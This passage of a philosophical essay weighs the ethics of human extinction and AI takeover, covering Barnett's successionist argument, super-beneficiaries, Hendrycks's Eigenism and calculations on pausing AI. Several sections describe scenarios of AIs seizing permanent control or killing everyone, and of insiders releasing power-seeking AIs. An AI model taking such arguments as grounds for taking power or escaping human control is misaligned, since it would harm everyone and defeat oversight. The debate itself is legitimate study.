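Opponents of regulation use cost-benefit arguments too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present, because AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about the danger. But disagreement doesn't make the probability zero, and in Jones's baseline even a 0.5% probability justifies heavy spending. McGinnis's point about the benefits is stronger. Safety research costs money, but rules that slow AI down would also delay any cures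 it might find, and the calculations above don't include that delay.

Cost-benefit analysis also gives no extra weight to everyone dying together. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance that five-ninths of Americans die in a single catastrophe counts the same as 181,500 certain deaths in scattered accidents. An official using it to compare Parfit's two wars would conclude that the last 1% of deaths adds little. Anyone who disagrees needs a reason that doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

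As a partial remedy, Shulman and Thornley suggest counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including any commitment to humanity's future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on refuges where a few survivors could shelter and later rebuild. Such refuges would otherwise fail the test because they would save hardly anyone now alive. However, people's willingness to pay for humanity's survival doesn't explain why it matters.

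### Why humanity's end might be worse than the deaths

Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference from extinction is that others will outlive them, and it isn't obvious why that should matter so much.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks the end of humanity matters because much of what we value depends on people coming after us. Suppose that everyone now alive will live out a normal life, but no more children will be born. A scientist whose research needs another fifty years of work might well give it up. Scheffler thinks many ordinary activities would also seem less worthwhile, because we value them partly on the understanding that later people will care about similar things. Toby Handfield explains in *A good exit* that, on Scheffler's view, our confidence that anything matters depends on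 humanity having a future.

Handfield has a simple model of this kind of loss. Let *n* be the number of generations that will ever live. The wellbeing of generation *i* is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

where *p*ᵢ stands for the goods that it produces and enjoys itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for the goods it gets from later generations continuing its projects. To take an example, let each generation's own goods be worth 60, and let having successors add another 20. The last generation has only 60. If it has children, its own total rises to 80, but the children become the last generation and have 60 themselves.

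Continuing the species may look like passing the misfortune of extinction on to a later generation. The philosopher James Lenman argued that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference when the misfortune comes, since some generation has to suffer it. Handfield accepts that extinction is inevitable but points out that having children makes the parents' generation better off without making the children worse off, since they wouldn't otherwise have existed. So even on a person-affecting view, a generation has a reason to continue the species.

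Scheffler's point adds little to the case against the AI disaster that people fear most. If an AI system kills everyone in 2035, each victim loses decades of life, and the failure of their projects is probably a small loss by comparison. The point has more force when extinction involves no early deaths. It might also apply to people who have already died, since their projects would end too, but Handfield doubts that it extends very far into the past. He thinks that if everyone abandoned philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his own projects much more than Plato's.

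Johann Frick gives a different reason, which doesn't depend on anyone's projects. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he considers the view that we should sustain humanity because it has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake. The philosopher Fanciullo explains the idea by comparing humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. If we value such things properly, we are disposed to make sure they survive.

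Preserving something valuable is different from producing as much of it as possible. Someone who loves Venice will want to protect it from flooding, but needn't want to build more Venices. Similarly, someone can want humanity to survive without thinking that 10³⁸ people would be better than ten billion. Frick can therefore oppose extinction without accepting that adding good lives makes the world better.

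Handfield doubts that a longer history is better in itself. He imagines one human species that has about as many people at any one time as New York City and soon dies out, and another that has about as many as the English town of Swindon and lasts far longer. Both contain the same number of lives in total, and the lives are equally good, so he sees no reason to prefer either. Frick can agree about this case, because people can be attached to the humanity that already exists without having a view about which of two imaginary species should have existed.

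In *The Precipice*, Ord also argues that the past gives us reason to prevent extinction. He draws on the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Some 10,000 generations have passed on what they learned and built. We can't repay them, but we can do the same for the people who come after us, and if we let humanity die out, we would be the first generation that failed to do so. This may move people who feel grateful to their ancestors. Others will answer that nobody agreed to the partnership, and that receiving a gift doesn't oblige anyone to have children.

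Ord also argues from humanity's character. We would call a person reckless if he risked the rest of his life for a small gain this week, and Ord thinks a civilisation that neglects its greatest dangers shows similar vices. This is an argument against carelessness more than extinction. If a civilisation took every reasonable precaution and died out anyway, it would have shown no vice, but most people would still think something terrible had happened.

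### Whose reasons are they?

Handfield concludes that our strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial. They come from our ties to particular descendants and shared projects, much as a mother's reasons to help her daughter come from being her mother. These reasons are strongest for the people who would otherwise be last. Someone without those ties, looking at the whole of human history, would have weaker reasons to care whether it ended now or later.

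He thinks the impartial reasons will eventually favour extinction. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, other stars will fail too, and at some point any new life may be so bad that it would be better not to create it. The last generations might still want descendants to carry on their work, but they would have to choose between that wish and sparing those descendants miserable lives. This is no reason to welcome extinction now, because people in the nearer future could have very good lives.

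Partial reasons also restrict who could take our place. Handfield says that if unrelated aliens happened to produce the culture we hope our descendants will create, it would do nothing for our own wellbeing, because later achievements have to continue ours to benefit us. On this view, if AI successors killed us, their achievements would be no consolation, even if they wrote better music than we do.

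In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons against extinction. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because they are harms to existing people. On her contractualist view, someone who is never born cannot complain of having been left out, and the loss of civilisation is not by itself a complaint on any particular person's behalf.

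On her view, it would still be wrong for an AI system to kill everyone. Her view differs from Frick's on a painless extinction that everyone accepts. Suppose people gradually stop having children because they prefer the company of machines, and the last of them die contented at ninety. Frick could agree with her that nobody has been wronged and still think something of great value has been lost.

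Frick also denies that extinction is wrong because it prevents good lives. Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) challenges him and Finneron-Burns by disputing their assumption that merely possible people have no claims on us. If possible people did have claims, contractualists might have to take them into account, but would then have to explain why a couple who decide against a third child haven't wronged anybody.

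### Do other values lead to the same place?

One can also argue for survival without settling which values are correct. Gavin Leech's *Existential risk as common cause* begins with someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. Extinction would permanently end all experience of art, so this person has a reason to prevent it. Leech argues that the same goes for friendship, knowledge, justice and many other things people value for their own sake. To show that preventing extinction should come first, he must also show that extinction is fairly likely, could happen fairly soon, and is something we can affect.

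Leech is 70% confident in his argument and lists the people who can reject it. People who are almost certain that nothing will change the odds have no reason to try, and nihilists deny that there are moral reasons. Kantians and Aristotelians may think that we should honour a value in our own conduct rather than try to produce more of it. Egoists and "parochialists", who put the people close to them ahead of any number of distant strangers, can also ignore the argument. It also fails for people who think life is bad on balance, and for those who don't use probabilities to make moral decisions. People who want only enough of a good thing, or who think a future of enormous suffering would be worse than extinction, may have other priorities.

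Common-sense morality is partly parochial and is often more about honouring values than promoting them, so many ordinary people could be on this list. But a parochialist's children would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else's, so he can ignore the argument about future art and still care a great deal about the risk.

Leech considered exempting people with person-affecting views but had doubts, because they would probably have to act if the chance of extinction within a lifetime were about 1%. A commenter replied that, by one model, reducing existential risk costs about $100,000 per life saved, far more than malaria bednets. Another cited estimates of $3 to $1,000 per life for work on AI. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their package would save an expected five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. That is a low price for a government that values each citizen's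 life at $7 million, but a donor who wants to save as many present lives as possible would do better with bednets, at about $4,000 a life, unless the AI work costs much less per life than the package as a whole.

Another commenter argued that extinction would also end cruelty, injustice and pain, so people who care most about preventing these might converge on wanting it. Leech answered that few people have preventing them as their main value. This may be true, but the reply depends on the further premise that most people think the good in the future will outweigh the bad.

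Some religious arguments do reach Leech's conclusion from different premises. Stefan Riedener, in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, argues that Christian morality also makes reducing existential risk extremely important, though for different reasons from those of effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money). But one Christian suggested in reply to Leech that the far future might be partly God's responsibility, which would reduce ours.

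The convergence is also less complete for AI than for an asteroid, because AI successors might carry on some of what people value. They could satisfy someone who valued only mathematical knowledge, but not someone who valued human families.

### If AI takes control but spares our lives

Suppose AI systems take permanent control of the world without killing anyone. People keep their homes and have enough to eat, but they no longer decide anything important. Shulman and Thornley's calculation gives this outcome no weight, because their definition of a catastrophe requires five billion deaths. Jones's model leaves it out too, because the model covers only the risk of death. Economists could ask people what they would pay to keep control of their future, but they couldn't infer the answer from the value of a statistical life.

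Scheffler's and Handfield's arguments do apply, but how strongly depends on what people could still do under AI rule. Handfield says we should worry mainly about the end of our culture, and less about the end of our biological species. If humans still ran their own communities and carried on with science, music and religion, much of what earlier generations cared about would survive. If they lived like animals in a well-kept reserve, the species would survive without most of its projects.

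Finneron-Burns notes that Frick leaves open what it would mean for humanity to survive. She observes that people often include their reasons for valuing humanity in their definition of it. Someone who values humanity's capacity to govern itself might say that humanity had ended in the reserve, while someone who values humanity as a wonder of nature might say that it had been saved.

A simpler common-sense objection is that it is wrong to take power over people without their consent, even if you treat them kindly afterwards. Most people would object to a bloodless conquest by another country, and they can object to an AI takeover for the same reason, without counting deaths or deciding what makes humanity valuable. The objection is clearest for those who lose their freedom and harder to make for people born generations later, who, like the victims of Parfit's energy policy, would probably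 never have existed otherwise.

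## Whether impartial utilitarianism favours human survival if AIs could replace us

Total utilitarians have to ask what AIs would do with the world after a takeover, whereas people who object to the takeover because nobody consented to it don't. If the AIs built a civilisation full of good lives, it could contain most of the value that Bostrom wanted to protect, even if no humans survived.

In early 2025 the writer Matthew Barnett used this point against effective altruists who want to slow down AI development. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he still considers himself an effective altruist and shares their antispeciesism, the refusal to favour beings because of their species. He thinks the usual case for delay depends on dropping that principle.

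### Barnett's argument

The argument he has in mind starts from Bostrom's claim that even a small cut in existential risk is worth far more than faster progress. It adds that AI poses such a risk, and that delaying AI would give researchers time to reduce it. Delay then seems worthwhile even if some people now alive die waiting for medicines that AI would have invented.

Barnett replies that the two claims concern different disasters. His argument runs roughly as follows:

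1. What Bostrom's argument protects is the value of a vast future civilisation.
2. If AIs killed or disempowered us, they would probably go on to build such a civilisation themselves.
3. An impartial utilitarian gives equal weight to equal welfare, whether a human or an AI enjoys it.
4. So an AI takeover would not destroy that value merely by removing humans, as an asteroid would.

Using Bostrom's argument to support delay therefore requires the further premise that the AIs' civilisation would be worth much less than ours. Barnett says he has rarely seen anyone defend this premise with evidence. He suspects that many supporters of delay really want to preserve the human species for its own sake, which is not a utilitarian aim.

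He agrees that it would be a moral disaster for everyone alive to die, and that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay on the grounds that the AIs would feel nothing or would cause immense suffering. But he claims the usual argument doesn't establish either outcome. He finds it plausible, but doesn't assert, that AI successors would produce as much welfare as humans. In the discussion of an earlier post, from 2024, he put at more than 30% the chance that alignment work (research on giving AIs the goals we intend) is harmful by total utilitarian standards. He still supports that work because it would protect people who exist now.

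Barnett compares an AI takeover with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. The humans alive today, whom he calls "shumanity", will die out in about a century whatever happens with AI, and different people with different values will inherit the world. Nobody calls this an existential catastrophe, so he asks why it would be so much worse if AIs inherited the world instead.

One difference is that children don't usually kill their parents. This is decisive for common-sense morality but matters much less to a total utilitarian, because the years of life taken from eight billion people are few compared with the years in the 10²³ or more lives that might follow. The comparison with children therefore works fairly well against a total utilitarian, provided the AIs' lives would be about as good as those of our descendants.

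Some of Barnett's critics were happy to give up the utilitarian argument. One said that he distrusts utilitarianism in extreme cases and just thinks human extinction would be very bad. Barnett answered with a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first, although it ends the species. They probably would, but the first future also offers everyone alive a century of happiness. Preferring it would show that people don't value the survival of the species above everything else, but not how much they would give up for it.

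### Whether the successors would have good lives

The simplest utilitarian reply to Barnett is that AIs might have no experiences. If welfare consists of good and bad experiences, a universe populated only by AIs that feel nothing would contain no welfare.

Barnett thinks consciousness is unlikely to be so rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it may arise in many kinds of sophisticated mind. He adds that the leading scientific theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way. Some utilitarians care about satisfied preferences more than feelings, so for them an AI might matter morally without being conscious.

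One commenter argued that animals learn from pleasure and pain as they go along, within a single brain. In the main method of training AI, by contrast, a separate procedure scores the system's output and adjusts its internal settings, and the system never receives the score. Pleasure and pain may have evolved to solve a problem that AI developers don't have. The commenter gave about a 20% chance that something like this is right and called the number made up.

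A total utilitarian who doubts that AIs would be conscious could still favour an AI future, because she weighs the probability of consciousness by the amount of welfare there would be. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the AI civilisation contains any experience, and that if it does, it contains *k* times as much welfare as a human-run one. Its expected value, relative to the human-run future, is *p* × *k*. The AI future is therefore better in expectation if *k* is more than about 1.43 when *p* is 70%, or more than 10 when *p* is 10%.

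*k* compares the welfare produced under AI rule with the welfare produced under human rule, including that of any AIs humans chose to make. Computers might run far more minds than planets can feed, but that doesn't by itself make *k* large, because humans who stayed in charge could create digital minds too. *k* could also be negative. Another commenter worried that fear and stress might be useful to intelligent minds at work, in which case an AI economy could resemble a factory farm.

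So much depends on what the two civilisations would try to do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano once wrote that AIs may resemble corporations as much as they resemble our children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett answers that such AIs could still enjoy getting what they want. He doesn't see why an AI's wish for a paperclip is less worthy than a person's wish for a luxury watch. He also points out that humans are not very good utilitarians. Most eat meat, and most would rather keep wild land as it is than cover it with data centres full of happy AIs.

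A critic in the 2024 discussion replied with a small model. Imagine a million possible sets of values, one of which is utilitarianism. Humans hold a thousand of them, and we know that utilitarianism is on the list. If an AI aligned with humans gives each of the thousand equal weight, utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the total. An unaligned AI draws some number *S* of values at random from the same million. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is *S* in a million, and its weight if it is there is 1/*S*, so its expected weight is

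(*S* / 1,000,000) × (1 / *S*) = 1 / 1,000,000

On these numbers, utilitarians can expect a thousand times more influence under the aligned AI. The same holds for anyone whose values some humans already share.

Barnett objects that the model treats utilitarianism as a rare accident. "Create lots of good experiences" is a simple idea, and he thinks many kinds of mind might arrive at it, just as many civilisations might think of building pyramids. AIs also learn from human writing and will probably pick up human moral concepts. The critic doubts that simplicity explains why some humans are utilitarians, since humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and AIs may lack one or both. Barnett replies that autistic people, who on average share others' emotions less readily, seem anecdotally more likely to be utilitarians. This is weak evidence even about humans, and we can infer very little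 from it about a mind with no empathy.

A second critic, who works on AI safety, argued that most of the welfare in the future will come from people who set out to create it. Suppose 10% of wealth belongs to altruists who want to fill computers with good lives, and the other 90% to people who want status. If the status-seekers mostly spend their money on beautiful land or the finest stars, the altruists can buy computing power cheaply. A civilisation with few altruists could still produce a great deal of good.

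Barnett answered that selfish happiness counts just as much as happiness created out of altruism. A huge population of AIs, each consuming a little, might have more total happiness than ten billion very rich humans. But selfish AIs would produce that much only if they kept creating more AIs, and the critic thought they might not want to.

When asked how much was at stake, the second critic guessed that human control would achieve between a twentieth and a fifth of the value of what he considers the best possible future, and that control by unaligned AIs would achieve between a hundredth and a twentieth. If the middle of each range is right, an AI takeover would lose around four fifths of the value of a human-run future, which is enough to count as an existential catastrophe. He also admitted that the published longtermist arguments for preferring human control are relatively weak, which he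 found embarrassing for the field.

This dispute was partly about what "unaligned" means. Barnett was thinking of AIs that companies have trained to be helpful and docile but that don't fully share our preferences, like employees who don't share all of their employer's aims. The first critic said this sounded like fairly successful alignment. Barnett is more convincing about such AIs than about a system that kills eight billion people to get its way, since the killing is evidence that the system doesn't care much about welfare.

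### Whether children are different from AIs

The same critics thought that human succession is safer than AI succession because children inherit more from us. They share our biology and grow up in our culture, so their values usually resemble their parents'. One critic said he would count it as a serious loss if a coming generation cared about nothing but war and slavery, but he doesn't expect that to happen.

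Barnett asks whose values "our values" are, since humans disagree, and suggests replacing the phrase with "North American values" to see how arbitrary it sounds. He also notes that utilitarianism barely existed as a movement five hundred years ago, so human culture has not preserved it for long. Utilitarians who fear that AIs will drift from their values should therefore have the same fear about their great-grandchildren.

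They probably should, but to a lesser degree. Barnett's history shows that utilitarianism can appear in human societies that lacked it, which is mildly reassuring about human descendants. Nobody has comparable evidence about societies of AIs. The critics' argument that human rule will be better "by our lights" is a good reason to prefer it, but it is an impartial utilitarian reason only if human rule also leads to more welfare.

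### Why uncertainty doesn't make the two futures equal

Barnett thinks we should suspend judgment because we know so little about AI civilisations, which could be much better or much worse than ours. One critic objected that even if Barnett calls people speciesist, he still has to show that a future with AIs in our place would have similar value to one where humans survive.

Even if their expected values were exactly equal, a utilitarian would have a reason to keep humans in charge for now. Suppose the human future is worth 1, and the AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Handing over today has an expected value of 1. If humans wait, they may learn which it is. Let *q* be the chance that they would then hand over if the AI future turned out to be worth 2. The expected value of waiting is

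½ × 1 + ½ × [2*q* + (1 − *q*)] = 1 + *q*/2

Waiting is better whenever *q* is above zero. It is worth 1.5 if humans would certainly make the right choice, and 1.05 if there is only a one in ten chance that they would. The gain comes from being able to change course, and AIs that had seized power might not give that power back.

When a commenter made this point about option value, Barnett replied that it assumes humans are especially good judges of the future, when AIs might reflect on morality just as well. He added that delay is not neutral, because people now alive will die during it. The first reply would justify letting AIs advise us, but it is a poor reason to let them take over before anyone knows whether they reflect well. The second matters a lot if we care mainly about people now alive, but it adds almost nothing to Bostrom's calculation.

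Even a small difference in value between a human-run future and an AI-run one would give a total utilitarian strong reason to favour the better one. Suppose that the galaxies stay usable for a billion years, as assumed earlier, and that a human-run future would be 1% better. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would then be worth 1% of 1% of the whole future, enough to justify a delay of up to 100,000 years. If the AI-run future were 1% better, the same calculation would favour hastening the takeover. Barnett's conclusion that alignment work is "approximately neutral" therefore doesn't give a utilitarian a stable policy, but it does give them a strong reason to find out which future is better before anyone makes an irreversible choice.

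The critic who works on AI safety remarked that, if Barnett is right about how humans and unaligned AIs will use their resources, either kind of future will waste an enormous amount of potential welfare. A utilitarian who believed this should favour a third option, in which humanity designs a successor carefully and hands over power willingly, instead of building whatever AI comes first.

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

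Utilitarians often support equality because a thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an exception, a "utility monster" that gets far more welfare from every resource than anyone else would, however much it already has. If a loaf of bread gives a person one unit of welfare and always gives the monster a thousand, total welfare is highest when the monster gets all the bread and everyone else starves.

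Most readers have taken this as an objection to utilitarianism, but a fanciful one, since no such creature exists. AI might create one. In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that turns electricity into euphoria thousands of times more intense than ours. If the AI's euphoria outweighs what residents lose, a utilitarian seems bound to say yes.

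Shulman and Bostrom discussed the same possibility in their paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, and called such a being a "super-beneficiary". According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a hostile essay about utilitarianism in the AI industry, they argued that total wellbeing would be much greater in the long run in a world populated by super-beneficiaries. To conclude from this that we should create such a world, we would also have to assume that we ought to maximise total wellbeing whatever else is at stake. Shulman and Bostrom went on to describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%.

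The arithmetic explains the appeal of the split, even though it may sound insulting. Suppose that AIs turn resources into welfare a thousand times as efficiently as humans do. The table gives total welfare as a multiple of what humans could achieve with all the resources, and uses Bostrom's estimate of 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster.

| Who gets the resources | Total welfare | What eight billion humans have |
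|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | 1 | 10 trillion stars |
| AIs get everything | 1,000 | Nothing |
| AIs get 99.99%, humans 0.01% | 999.9 | A billion stars, or one for every eight people |

A total utilitarian loses only one part in ten thousand by accepting the split. Humans get less than they might have had, but vastly more than they have today. Every eight people would have a star, and it is hard to see how they would use a second. If the alternative were a coin toss between the first two rows, both sides should prefer the split. Someone unsure whether utilitarianism is true can also accept the split, because it scores well on both views she takes seriously.

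AI Frontiers objects that the split still shows what utilitarians care about most, and that they would almost certainly choose the AIs if they could not have both. That may be true of a strict total utilitarian, but not of someone who wanted the compromise because she was unsure of the theory. In practice, humans with a ten-thousandth of the world's resources would depend on the AIs to keep the agreement, and the small loss of welfare from breaking it would give the AIs only a weak reason to keep it. The split also assumes that civilisation will spread across the stars, since 0.01% of Earth's land is only about the size of Connecticut.

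### Successionism and the AI companies

AI Frontiers published its essay in September 2026. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post recommending the essay, names Hendrycks as the author. The essay calls the belief that AIs should replace humans "successionism" and describes two groups who might hold it. Utilitarians would favour replacement if it led to more welfare. "Accelerationists" want more intelligence, complexity and use of energy, and think evolution is heading towards these anyway.

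The essay puts the computer scientist Richard Sutton in the second group. Sutton has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it. Asked about human extinction, he said it would be "OK" if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That remark might appeal to a utilitarian, but his claim of inevitability is a different kind of argument. Even if AIs were certain to replace us, this wouldn't make it good, any more than the certainty of death makes it good to die young. Welfare-based successionists, unlike those who value intelligence for its own sake, would also have to change their minds if AIs turned out to feel nothing or to suffer.

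AI Frontiers considers utilitarians the greater danger because their view sounds kind and they have more influence. In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep AIs under human control, and utilitarian employees conclude that this would deprive countless future AIs of good lives. Even if they don't want anyone to die, they might then release AIs able to take power, accepting some risk of extinction. The essay calls this an "insider threat" and recommends that the US government block such people's influence once AI research no longer depends on them.

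The evidence is much too weak to support this conclusion. The only numbers come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about one in ten AI professionals would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than we are, and about one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These are personal estimates, and the essay cites no survey to back them up. Someone can also think AIs will be morally superior without being a utilitarian. Much of the remaining evidence is about who in effective altruism has worked with, lived with or married whom, which is a poor guide to what a person would do in an emergency.

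Two quotations are more direct. Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But the essay links both men to Forethought, which is not an AI company. It also acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by one human, not with democracy, and that perhaps none of the company employees it names would endorse extinction.

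The worry remains that a few people who accept a gamble could impose it on everyone else. But a utilitarian has reasons not to do what the essay describes. If she is wrong about the AIs, nobody can undo the mistake. If she concludes that she should defy a democratic vote and risk eight billion lives, she is more likely to have made an error in her reasoning than to have found a rare exception to the rule against doing such things. She may also give weight to people's rights because she has doubts about utilitarianism. One commenter on Barnett's 2024 post put helping AIs to replace us in the same category as committing crimes for utilitarian reasons. These considerations make a good case for restraint, though a committed maximiser could in principle set them aside if enough welfare were at stake. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed has a firmer reason to refuse.

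*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* describes the essay as well informed and urges effective altruists to be ready to answer it. A commenter there complained that the essay assumes impartiality is wrong because its conclusion is unwelcome. Slave owners would also have disliked impartial utilitarianism's conclusion that they should free their slaves. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting every strong reaction, but freeing the slaves would have ended a wrong against other people, whereas here impartiality might be used to excuse one.

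### Eigenism

The alternative that AI Frontiers recommends is Hendrycks's own theory, which he calls Eigenism, from the German *eigen*, meaning "own". An agent should maximise

*S* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*w*ₙ

where *w* is each being's welfare and *c*, between 0 and 1, is how closely that being is connected to the agent. If *c* is 1 for everybody, this is the total utilitarian sum. If it is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, it is egoism. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between, so that parents may put their own child ahead of two strangers without ignoring the strangers.

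He measures connectedness by information. A person's identity is a pattern of memories, values, relationships and traits, and other people carry parts of it. When several people carry the same part, they divide the credit for it equally. Suppose Ana's pattern contains 100 bits of information. She alone holds 60, she shares 30 with a close friend, and the last 10 encode a language that she and the friend share with eight strangers. Ana's weight is then (60 + 30/2 + 10/10)/100, or 0.76. Now suppose ninety AIs arrive that speak the language but share nothing else with her.

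| | Weight before the AIs arrive | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.76 | 0.751 |
| Her friend | 0.16 | 0.151 |
| The eight strangers together | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| The ninety AIs together | none | 0.09 |

The weights always add up to 1. A trillion AIs of this kind could not have a combined weight above 0.1, because they would only be sharing the same credit for the language among more AIs. This is how Hendrycks avoids the conclusion that a hundred trillion barely contented AIs could be worth more than a billion flourishing humans. He applies the same idea to communities. In his example, the mayor of Chicago should protect the city's shared history and relationships, and a blissful supercomputer that has no part in them has little claim to the city's parks.

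*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* points out that the fixed total has other implausible implications. If everyone in the world is miserable, adding people who are slightly less miserable improves the score, because it shifts weight away from those who are worse off. If someone is being tortured, adding a million exact copies of him who suffer in the same way makes things hardly any worse. The blog post also objects that Eigenism gives the wrong reason for loving one's family. A father should help his daughter for her sake, not because she carries part of his pattern, yet under the theory he should save a stranger's child first if that child resembled him more.

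By the blog post's reckoning, the weights in an appendix to Hendrycks's paper make a person matter to himself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does, so he could rank one enjoyable meal above feeding everybody in India. Hendrycks describes these estimates as illustrative, but common-sense morality is far less selfish. The commenter who compared utilitarianism's critics to slave owners was not alone in objecting to such partiality. Someone else replying under *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* asked whether Eigenism would justify sexism or racism, since people may be more closely connected to others like themselves. Hendrycks says that shared traits such as race provide only "negligible" reasons to care about someone, but critics think they should provide none.

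Eigenism gives humans a reason not to replace themselves with strangers, but the reasons it gives an AI depend on what that AI is connected to. Hendrycks warns that a single powerful model serving hundreds of millions of people would have almost no connection to any of them. If it destroyed one of its users, it would lose "nothing of itself". He therefore wants each AI to build a long private history with particular people, so that protecting them becomes part of protecting itself. Nobody knows whether such ties would hold once the AI no longer needed its human partners. Without such ties, an AI that adopted Eigenism would care less about human welfare than a utilitarian AI would.

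## Whether the interests of people alive today favour delaying AI

About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could cure disease and ageing, each year of delay might lead to tens of millions of deaths that it could have prevented. These deaths carry little weight in Bostrom's 2003 argument, but they matter a great deal on a person-affecting view. Nearly everyone alive now will be dead in a century unless medicine improves enormously. An AI catastrophe would take away the decades they have left, but successful AI might give them centuries. Someone who leaves out future generations may therefore have a reason to speed up AI development even when a total utilitarian has a reason to delay it.

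### Barnett's calculation

Matthew Barnett made this point with numbers during the 2025 discussion of his argument about AI successors. He was replying to Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who favoured slowing down. Barnett supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 63 million people die each year, and he expected the number to reach 74 million by 2035, so he took 68 million as the average. Over the pause that makes

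68 million × 10 = 680 million deaths

or about 8.3% of everyone alive. The pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth about 82 million lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. On these figures it costs the present population eight times as many lives as it saves. To break even, it would have to lower the risk by 8.3 points, or 0.83 points for each year it lasted. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would fail, since about 1.7% of people would die in the meantime.

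The calculation assumes that AI would prevent all of those deaths. If it could prevent only a quarter of them, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.2 points a year. Slow clinical trials make less difference than one might expect, because a ten-year pause delays the cures by ten years whether they would have arrived in 2030 or 2045.

Barnett also counts the death of a ninety-year-old the same as the death of a child, which he justifies by the hope that AI would greatly lengthen both lives. Suppose instead that AI would add only ten years to each life, and that the average person has forty years left without it. The pause would then lose 6.8 billion years of life. Each percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 8.2 billion people × 50 years × 1%, or 4.1 billion years, so the pause would have to lower the risk by about 1.7 points over the whole decade to save as many years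 as it loses. Barnett's one-point reduction is still too small, but much closer to the reduction needed.

This argument also depends on the assumption that pausing AI means pausing the medical research that relies on it. Nanda thought other policies could achieve much of the safety benefit and still allow much better biotechnology. If he is right, some of the 680 million people who would otherwise die during the pause would be saved, which leaves fewer deaths to weigh against the one-point risk.

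Nanda agreed that a pause is bad for someone who gives no weight to future lives and expects it to reduce the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but he expected a notably larger reduction. Barnett had taken a low risk figure from one of Nanda's old posts. Nanda had meant that figure as a lower bound he thought easy to defend, not as his own estimate.

Nanda also thought slowing down AI seemed to be in his own interest, since he was in his mid-twenties and unlikely to die of natural causes soon. Barnett answered that a typical American man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, which was close to Barnett's estimate of his own chance of being killed by AI in the next twenty years. Nanda thought the danger from AI was higher than that. He conceded that if the choice were between a 98% chance of safe superintelligence in two years and a 99% chance after waiting twenty,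 he could see the selfish argument for going ahead. But he also cared about humanity surviving, even though he thought total utilitarianism was silly.

### Bostrom's operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that moving quickly is often best for people alive today. This puts him at odds with Nanda, which might surprise readers who know only his earlier work. He deliberately leaves "superintelligence" loosely defined, but roughly means AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may reasonably accept a high risk of dying in surgery or wait for a better surgeon, though waiting is also risky.

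His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

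which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The general version allows for different death rates and for changes in how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. With a constant death rate *m*, the average remaining life is 1/*m* years. If each year is worth *q*₀ without superintelligence and *q*₁ with it, launching is better when

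*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI gave people only 20 more years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 66.7%.

Even 33% is far above the risk most people would accept from a new technology. But the model compares only developing AI now with never developing it, and few people who want to slow AI down want to stop it forever.

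### How long to wait

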